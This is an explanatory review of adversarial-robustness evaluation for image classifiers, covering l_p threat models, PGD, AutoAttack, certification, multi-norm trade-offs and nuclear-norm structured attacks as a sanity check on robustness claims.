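# Structured Adversarial Attacks as a Sanity Check on Robustness Claims

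## How defences against adversarial examples are tested

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although its true label has not changed. It is usually a photograph with slightly changed pixel values, such as one in which a person still sees a dog but the classifier outputs "frog". Researchers have proposed many defences, and they have tested most of them with a single kind of alteration, a small change whose size they limit with a mathematical distance called an l_p norm. Structured attacks alter the image in other ways, such as blurring it, bending it, shifting its colours or covering it in simulated snow. Some researchers recommend these attacks as a sanity check on defences that already score well on the usual test.

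### The attacker's problem

No classifier can withstand every possible change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

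What the attacker wants can be narrow or loose. In the terms of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack only if it gives the particular label that the attacker chose. What the attacker may change is the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\delta$ for the change. Let $L$ be the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. The untargeted attacker then has to solve

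$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S$ contains the allowed changes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker has done this.

Nobody can compute that share exactly for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench*. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound, because the attack may have been too weak to find changes that would have fooled the model on some of those images.

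### Measuring the size of a change

If the four grey pixels in a patch change from 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 103, 116, 140 and 172, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the differences are 3, −4, 0 and 12.

- The l_1 distance adds up the absolute differences: 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19.
- The l_2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean one, is the square root of the summed squares: √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13.
- The l_infinity distance is the largest single difference: 12.

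Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which means dividing each figure by 255 to get about 0.075, 0.051 and 0.047. An l_p ball is the set of all images within a fixed l_p distance of the original. That distance is the distortion budget, usually written epsilon.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is the field's main test bed. The usual budgets for it are 8/255 in l_infinity and 0.5 in l_2, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 as the reference budget in l_1. For ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, the paper uses 4/255 in l_infinity, 3.0 in l_2 and 40 in l_1.

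The four-pixel change above exceeds the l_infinity budget, since 12 is more than 8, but is well within the l_2 budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8 levels stays within the l_infinity budget but gives an l_2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l_2 budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a score in one does not directly translate into a score in the other.

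### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to attack the maximisation problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the l_infinity version that Mądry and colleagues made popular, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The attacker starts from a random point inside the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Every pixel then moves by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the new image is outside the ball, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest image inside. For $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97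 and brightening raises the loss every time, steps of 2 take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and after that the clipping holds it at 108.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. Although the loss surface has many separate peaks, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the result did not depend heavily on where the search began. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack within the same ball that relies on gradients alone.

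Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small; adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current network, then updates the parameters on the altered images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, which they called "still far from satisfactory". The training objective covers only the changes in the set $S$, so the network learns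 to resist those changes and isn't rewarded for resisting others.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and its defences and can compute gradients through them. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only partial knowledge and often can only send inputs and see the outputs. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the norm because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

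A defended network can look much more robust than it is if it is tested only with adversarial examples made on an undefended one. When Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples on the defended CIFAR-10 network itself, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Examples made on an independently trained copy lowered it only to 64.2%, and examples made on an undefended version lowered it to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

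### AutoAttack

Poorly chosen settings for PGD can make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change if the network's outputs are all multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on images that the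 network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

### Certification by randomized smoothing

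Even a very good attack can only fail to find an adversarial example. Certification aims to prove that none exists in a stated set. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyse in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one wraps an existing classifier $f$ in a new classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the commonest answer. Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then no change with an l_2 norm smaller than

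$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The intuition is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so a large majority cannot become a minority.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly with such a guarantee) of 49% at an l_2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. They also proved that the guaranteed radius is the largest that can be certified from the two probabilities alone. For any change beyond it, some classifier $f$ with the same probabilities would make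 $g$ give a different answer, so the changes that can be certified form exactly an l_2 ball.

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound, and the two are occasionally close. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a small CIFAR-10 network, trained for a different certification method, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. The tradeoff is low accuracy on unaltered images, only 44.73% of which the network classifies correctly.

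### Why l_p balls, and where the scores stand

The l_p ball was a convenient starting point and has remained popular. l_p distances are easy to compute, and the projection that PGD needs has a closed form for l_2 and l_infinity, as Croce and Hein note. The balls are simple enough to prove theorems about, and a single number fixes the threat model, so two laboratories can compare results. In addition, a change of 8 levels per pixel rarely alters what a person sees in a picture. Mądry and colleagues described the l_infinity ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied, and suggested fuller accounts of perceptual similarity as a direction for later work.

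RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, formalised this convention by ranking models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the fixed budgets given above. It has separate rankings for l_infinity and l_2 attacks, and another for common image corruptions such as noise and blur. To enter, a classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must give the same output every time for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, so evaluating them properly requires an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks for the models they list.

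As of April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 in l_infinity had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It dates from 2024, and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The runner-up had scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, until an adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an undefended network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to zero under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading entry had a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

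These numbers reflect real progress on one well-defined task, but even within l_p balls, a defence's rank can depend on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l_2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking. RobustBench's creators call robustness to small l_p changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness".

### The 2020 proposal

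In *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) argued that some defences that clean up an image before classifying it may work only because the usual perturbations lack a certain structure. Their example was ME-Net, which hides random pixels and fills them in again, on the assumption that natural images have a simple, low-rank structure and adversarial noise does not. An attacker can remove this difference by giving the noise a low-rank structure too, as their own attack does. They concluded that testing a defence against various structured adversarial examples seems to be "a reasonable defense sanity check". In a revised version, *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021), they supported the call for more diverse attacks by noting that many defences had withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

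A sanity check is a test that a sound claim should pass easily. A single structured attack that defeats a classifier while preserving the true labels refutes an unqualified claim that the classifier is robust to adversarial examples. If the claim is only that the classifier resists l_infinity changes of up to 8/255, an attack whose changes exceed that limit does not refute it. A classifier that passes the check has withstood particular attacks at particular budgets, which proves little about other attacks.

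## Why a good l_p score can give false confidence

An accurate l_p score can still mislead, because it measures robustness to only one set of perturbations. A classifier may withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel on 70% of test images, but an attacker may choose changes outside that set. Training against one set may barely improve robustness to another, and may even reduce it. A proof of robustness has the same limit, because it covers only the set named in the theorem.

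### Changes that look small and measure large

If a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person sees the same stripes in both images, but each of the 1,024 pixels has changed by 1. The l_2 distance between the images is √1,024 = 32, against a usual budget of 0.5, and the l_infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, against a usual budget of about 0.03.

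Replacing the stripes with a blank grey square changes each pixel by 0.5, which gives an l_2 distance of 16. By this measure, the blank square is closer to the original than the shifted stripes are. An evaluator who raised the budget to 32 to include the shift would also include the blank square.

A one-pixel shift changes a photograph less than it changes stripes, because photographs are smoother, but the change can still exceed the l_p budget. In a colour image of this size, the shift exceeds the l_2 budget once the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring pixels is more than about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. A single edge with a jump of more than 8 levels puts the shifted image outside the l_infinity ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make the general point that a one-pixel shift is subtle to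 a person but, for most images, large in any l_p metric.

Two changes of the same l_p size can also test a defence very differently. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier and passed the 18,062 images that fooled it to two detectors, programs that flag adversarial inputs. One image from DeepFool had an l_2 distance of 10.717 from its original, and one from the Basic Iterative Method, a close relative of PGD, had a distance of 10.728. Their l_1 and l_infinity distances were also nearly equal. Both detectors flagged the second image and neither flagged the first. Puccetti and colleagues chose such pairs to illustrate their point, and the distances are far above the usual budgets. The norms were still informative over the whole collection, where a simple model using only an image's l_1 distance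 predicted a detector's response about 83% of the time.

### Robustness to one change and weakness to another

Even an attacker who keeps to l_p changes may succeed by switching to another norm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several kinds of change at once. They began with a data model simple enough for a proof. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

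$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $p_0$ is at least one half and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sum of all of them carries a lot. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 3$, for example, $\eta$ is 0.03. The sum then has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

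Suppose one attacker has an l_infinity budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, and another has an l_1 budget of 2. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_0$ is safe from the l_infinity attacker, who can move $x_0$ from 1 to 0.94 at most. But the l_1 attacker can use the entire budget on $x_0$ and turn +1 into −1. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is safe from the l_1 attacker, who can move the sum by only 2, too little to change the sign of 300. But the l_infinity attacker can move all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each, which takes the sum from 300 to −300.

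A better classifier can't combine the two strengths either. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always answering +1. This is because the two attackers can produce identical data from inputs with opposite labels. If the l_infinity attacker lowers every weak feature of the inputs labelled +1 by $2\eta$, the strong feature still points to +1 with probability $p_0$, but the weak features now point to −1. If the l_1 attacker flips the strong feature of the inputs labelled −1, the strong feature also points to +1 with probability $p_0$, and the weak features still point to −1. The two groups of inputs then have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other.

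Real images are far more complicated than this, so the theorem makes a conflict plausible for them but doesn't prove one. To look for one, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with budgets of 0.3 in l_infinity, 10 in l_1 and 2 in l_2. They trained three networks against a single attack each and two against all three attacks. Of those two, one trained on every adversarial version of each image ("average") and the other only on the version with the highest loss ("max"). The last column below gives union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly when the attacker can pick the best of the attacks for each image.

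| Trained against | Unaltered images | l_infinity | l_1 | l_2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l_1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

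The l_infinity network is the clearest example of a misleadingly good score. It keeps 91.1% accuracy under the attack it was trained against, but does about as badly as an undefended network under l_1 and l_2 attacks. Training on all three attacks raises union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, to about 50%. It would be 71.8% if one network could match each single-attack network against its own attack, and the same images were hard for all three.

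Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which a defence makes attacks fail by hiding useful gradients, without making the model robust. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly zero. The first layer of the l_infinity network learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold, and an attacker who can raise each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push most of the black pixels over it. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can raise a few pixels much further and get past the threshold. PGD does not find these changes because the gradient is zero below the threshold and so does not show that a larger step would help. Attacks that use only the network's outputs, not its gradients, did find them. The networks trained on all three attacks also learned to ignore pixels below a threshold, so they appeared robust to l_1 and l_2 attacks until they were tested with gradient-free ones.

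The trade-off was milder on CIFAR-10. With an l_infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual one, the l_infinity network kept 71.0% accuracy under an l_infinity attack, 16.4% under an l_1 attack, and only 8.9% when the attacker could rotate and shift the image instead. The l_1 network did better under the attack it wasn't trained on, with 53.4% accuracy under l_infinity attacks and 66.2% under l_1 attacks. The best network trained on both had a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off.

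The fall from 71.0% to 16.4% is strong evidence that robustness need not carry over. The experiments are weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness inherently conflict, because gradient masking is a failure of the training method, and a different method might also close a five-point gap.

A high union accuracy can also give false confidence, because an attacker may mix two kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by splitting the budget between two attacks. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on l_infinity noise together with rotations and shifts, mixing lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing l_infinity and l_1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, roughly as their theory for linear classifiers predicts.

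### Certificates for wrong labels

Certification removes the worry that an attack was too weak, but not the worry about changes outside the ball. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, set out to make a certified classifier give a wrong label together with a certificate of robustness for it. Their Shadow Attack drops the l_p limit and looks for a change that is large but hard to notice. For a wrong class $\bar{y}$ it solves

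$$\min_{\delta} \; \left[\, L(\theta, x+\delta, \bar{y}) + a\,V(\delta) + b\,C(\delta) + c\,D(\delta) \,\right].$$

The first term pulls the image towards the wrong class, and the others are penalties with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. The total variation, $V$, is large when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so penalising it keeps the change smooth. A uniform tint has no total variation, so $C$ limits the average change in each colour channel. $D$ is large when red, green and blue change differently. The resulting change is mostly a soft pattern of lighter and darker patches, like shadows. The attacker tries the wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

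An attack on randomized smoothing needs a large majority of the noisy copies of an image to agree on the wrong label, because the certified radius depends on the size of that majority. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image, which pushes nearly all of them into the same wrong class. On images for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer, the version of the attack that could change the three colour channels separately always found an adversarial example. A version restricted to grey changes succeeded 98.5% of the time.

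On CIFAR-10, the false certificates were larger on average than the certificates for natural images at all four noise levels. At $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, the mean radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. The ImageNet results were weaker. The two means were almost equal at $\sigma = 0.25$ (0.31 and 0.30), but at $\sigma = 0.5$ the mean radius was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones. To save computation, the attack on ImageNet tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

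They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a defence that certifies l_infinity balls by calculating how far a change can spread through each layer of a network. With a budget of 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified a wrong label for about 33% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and the correct label for only 28% to 29% of natural images. With a budget of 2/255, it certified a wrong label for 46% of attacked images on small networks and 50% on large ones. (The paper's text gives the last figure as roughly 15%, which does not match its table.) The only evidence that the altered pictures still look natural is a set of printed examples.

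None of this contradicts the theorem behind the certificates. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within a certain radius of the image the classifier received, not that the answer is correct, and that image may already have been altered. Suppose the original has a certified l_2 radius of 0.47 and the altered copy has a radius of 0.65 for a different label. The two balls cannot overlap, since any image in both would need two labels. The two images must therefore be at least 1.12 apart, so each lies well outside the other's certified region.

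Certified accuracy on a test set also remains valid under the attack, because the evaluator starts from unaltered images and knows their labels. The mistake is to treat a certificate on a new image as a sign that the image is genuine. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) likewise objects that certificates do not distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, and warns of "a false sense of security" among users who do not know this. It also shows that certificates can help an attacker. An attack that exploits them found smaller adversarial changes than comparable attacks 74% more often.

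### What real attackers do

How much these gaps matter depends on whether anyone would use them. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- An *indistinguishable perturbation* starts from a given image and must be undetectable to a human.
- A *content-preserving perturbation* may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to evade a copyright filter, and the viewers will not mind.
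- A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that looks genuine, such as a disguise that security guards would not notice.
- A *content-constrained input* can be anything that carries a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- An *unconstrained input* can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Small l_p changes come closest to indistinguishable changes, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real system threatened by that kind. Stealth often helps an attacker, but it was not a strict requirement in the cases they considered. They also questioned the field's popular example of an attacker altering a stop sign almost invisibly to make a self-driving car crash. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag takes far less skill, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs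 anyway.

Evidence from the field is thin, but it supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found low-effort tricks that they describe as decades old. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, list these tricks as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

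The failure to find gradient-based attacks does not prove that there were none, because a successful attack may leave no record of how the attacker made the image. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) instead treats the same 9,000 samples as a sign that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, though it grants that these may differ from those used in computer vision. The two interpretations differ mainly in what they count as an adversarial technique. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new incidents.

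Attackers probably favor domain knowledge over gradient attacks because it takes less effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Gradient attacks also need access that outsiders rarely have, and attackers who query a system repeatedly to make up for this may be detected. Eykholt and colleagues tested a simple monitor that compares each query with the previous 50, and it caught PGD in 93 of 100 attempts on an adversarially trained network. An attacker could avoid detection by putting enough harmless queries between the attack queries, but this would take many more queries.

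Eykholt and colleagues recount a real attack that was far from any l_p ball. In 2018, two people in China took high-definition photographs of strangers, animated them with a deepfake app, and fed the result into a tax system's face-recognition check, using a modified phone that bypassed the camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. The faces only had to pass as live people, so they did not have to stay close to any particular starting image.

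This record weakens the case for l_p balls as a description of attackers and supports testing defences on large, visible changes that leave the content intact. Many structured attacks make such changes, but the record does not automatically support those that use gradients, because someone who blurs a logo is not optimising the blur against a network.

### What two 2026 papers tested

Evaluations have been slow to move outside l_p balls, although benchmarks such as ImageNet-UA now offer attacks that do. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of the type that prompted the 2020 proposal for structured tests. The defence repairs an image before classifying it, using a model that hides patches of the image and fills them in. The researchers fine-tuned the stronger versions on l_infinity attacks and then tested them on two "unseen threats", l_1 attacks with a budget of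 12 and l_2 attacks with a budget of 1. On CIFAR-10, the best version scored 65.11% against the l_1 attacks and 73.57% against the l_2 attacks.

This is a meaningful test, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results above show how badly an l_infinity defence can do under l_1 attacks. But "unseen" here means only that the attack uses a different norm. The one-pixel shift of the striped image has an l_1 distance of 1,024 and an l_2 distance of 32, so it is far outside these balls too.

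*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) studies whether adversarially trained classifiers abstain when they should. It defines adversarial attacks as small l_p-bounded changes and uses AutoAttack to measure robustness to them. It also tests common corruptions, which alter images in structured ways, but nobody chooses them to defeat the particular network. Those results therefore measure performance under ordinary damage, not under a determined attacker. The two papers are only examples and don't show how common either practice is.

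### The case for l_p tests

The best argument for l_p tests is that failing one is informative. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails inside a small ball fails against every attacker whose options include that ball. An evaluator can reject a claim that the undefended CIFAR-10 network is robust without further testing, because its accuracy drops to zero at 8/255. The argument assumes an attacker who can set individual pixel values, as the tax fraudsters could because they bypassed the camera. A vandal with a few stickers cannot produce most of the images in an l_infinity ball around a photograph of a stop sign.

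The other advantage of l_p claims is their precision. Other researchers can check a claim such as "robust to changes of up to 8/255", and they have done so. Gilmer and colleagues counted three papers that had together shown, by 2018, that 18 defences were less robust than reported. They found it disquieting that a field should depend so heavily on a number that later work so often corrects. But the corrections were possible only because the defenders had said exactly what their defences should withstand. A defender who vaguely promised to resist any natural-looking change could dismiss each successful attack as unnatural.

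A narrow robustness claim can be true but of little use. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but recognises unaltered signs less well than before. Adversarial training often involves this trade-off. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about eight points. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely an attacker is to use tiny perturbations, which an l_p score doesn't measure.

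## The low-rank attack behind the proposal

Kazemi and colleagues' 2020 attack keeps the usual white-box set-up but changes the norm that sets the distortion budget. An l_p norm treats an image as a list of numbers, so the norm of a change stays the same if the attacker shuffles the pixels. The 2020 attack treats the change as a matrix, in which rows and columns matter, and uses a norm under which simple patterns take up less of the budget than complicated ones. *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) extended the experiments to more networks and compared the attack with AutoAttack.

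### Singular values and the nuclear norm

The simplest kind of matrix comes from multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. If the column is (1, 2) and the row is (3, 5), the matrix has the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). Every row is a multiple of the same row, and the matrix has rank one. Any other matrix $D$ is a sum of such pieces,

$$D = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top,$$

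where the columns $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the rows $v_i^\top$. The positive numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of $D$, and their count $r$ is its rank. The l_2 norm of $D$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm, also known as the trace norm and written $\|D\|_*$, is their plain sum.

A nuclear budget therefore limits complex changes more tightly than simple ones of the same l_2 norm. A change to a 32 × 32 image with an l_2 norm of 1 has a nuclear norm of 1 if it has rank one, 2 if it has four equal singular values of 0.5, and √32, or about 5.66, if it has 32 equal singular values. An attacker with a fixed nuclear budget gets the largest l_2 change by using all of it on one rank-one pattern.

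Limiting the rank itself would be awkward because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, which puts it outside the allowed set. The nuclear norm is the standard substitute. For matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, it is the closest convex function that never exceeds the rank, a result that *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) builds on. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (Combettes and Pokutta, 2021) describes the nuclear ball of radius 1 as the set of all weighted averages of rank-one matrices of length 1. The ball also contains full-rank matrices, so limiting the nuclear norm favours simple patterns without requiring them.

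In the examples that Kazemi and colleagues print, a large nuclear-norm change looks like a blur. It varies smoothly across the image, whereas PGD noise jumps from pixel to pixel. The norm doesn't guarantee this smoothness. Vertical stripes one pixel wide have the sharpest possible edges, but the pattern has rank one because all its rows are the same. A change to a single pixel also has rank one. The blur is something observed in the changes that fool these networks, and the attacker creates it by adding a pattern to the image, not by applying a blur filter.

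### The Frank-Wolfe loop

With a nuclear budget of $\rho$, the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_* \le \rho} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Kazemi and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient $G_t$ of the loss with respect to the pixels and pretends that the loss is linear, with that gradient everywhere. The attacker then finds the point in the ball where this linear function is highest and moves part of the way towards it:

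$$S_t = \arg\max_{\|S\|_* \le \rho} \langle G_t, S\rangle = \rho\, u_1 v_1^\top, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,\delta_t + \gamma_t S_t.$$

Here $\langle G, S\rangle$ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the singular vectors for the largest singular value of $G_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The optimisation literature calls the first part the linear minimisation step because it usually states the problem as minimising the negative of the loss. The new change is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so it stays in the ball without projection. Each round adds one rank-one pattern, so if the attacker starts from the unaltered image, the change has rank at most five after five rounds.

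Suppose a patch of 2 × 2 pixels has the gradient

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the budget is 1. The singular values of $G$ are about 6.71 and 2.24, and the top pair of vectors is $u_1 = (1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $v_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The target of the first round is therefore

$$S = u_1 v_1^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & 0.22 \\ 0.67 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step size of 0.5, the attacker goes halfway, brightening the two upper pixels by 0.11 and the two lower ones by 0.34. The upper right pixel changes even though its gradient is zero, because it has to fit the pattern. An l_infinity step would leave that pixel unchanged.

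PGD on the same ball would first follow the gradient out of the ball and then project back. A step of 0.2 times $G$ gives a change with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1.0). Its singular values are 1.34 and 0.45, which add up to 1.79. The projection subtracts 0.39 from each, leaving 0.95 and 0.05, and rebuilds the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.18) and (0.62, 0.65). The projection requires all the singular values and vectors, and the result still has rank two.

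For an $m \times n$ matrix, the computation needed for the projection grows in proportion to $mn\min(m,n)$, according to Combettes and Pokutta, while a fast iterative method can find the top pair alone. In their timings on random matrices, the linear step's advantage grew with the size of the matrix. This advantage should matter little for CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, where running the network probably takes far longer than either calculation.

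The choice of algorithm mattered more for the strength of the attack. Kazemi and colleagues ran both methods on a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, that they had trained on l_infinity attacks. At a nuclear radius of 1, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.38% under PGD and 44.28% under Frank-Wolfe. At a radius of 3, the figures were 74.46% and 3.06%. Both methods search the same set of changes, so an evaluator who had run only PGD would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. A better step size might have closed much of the gap, so these results do not prove that projection is inherently worse.

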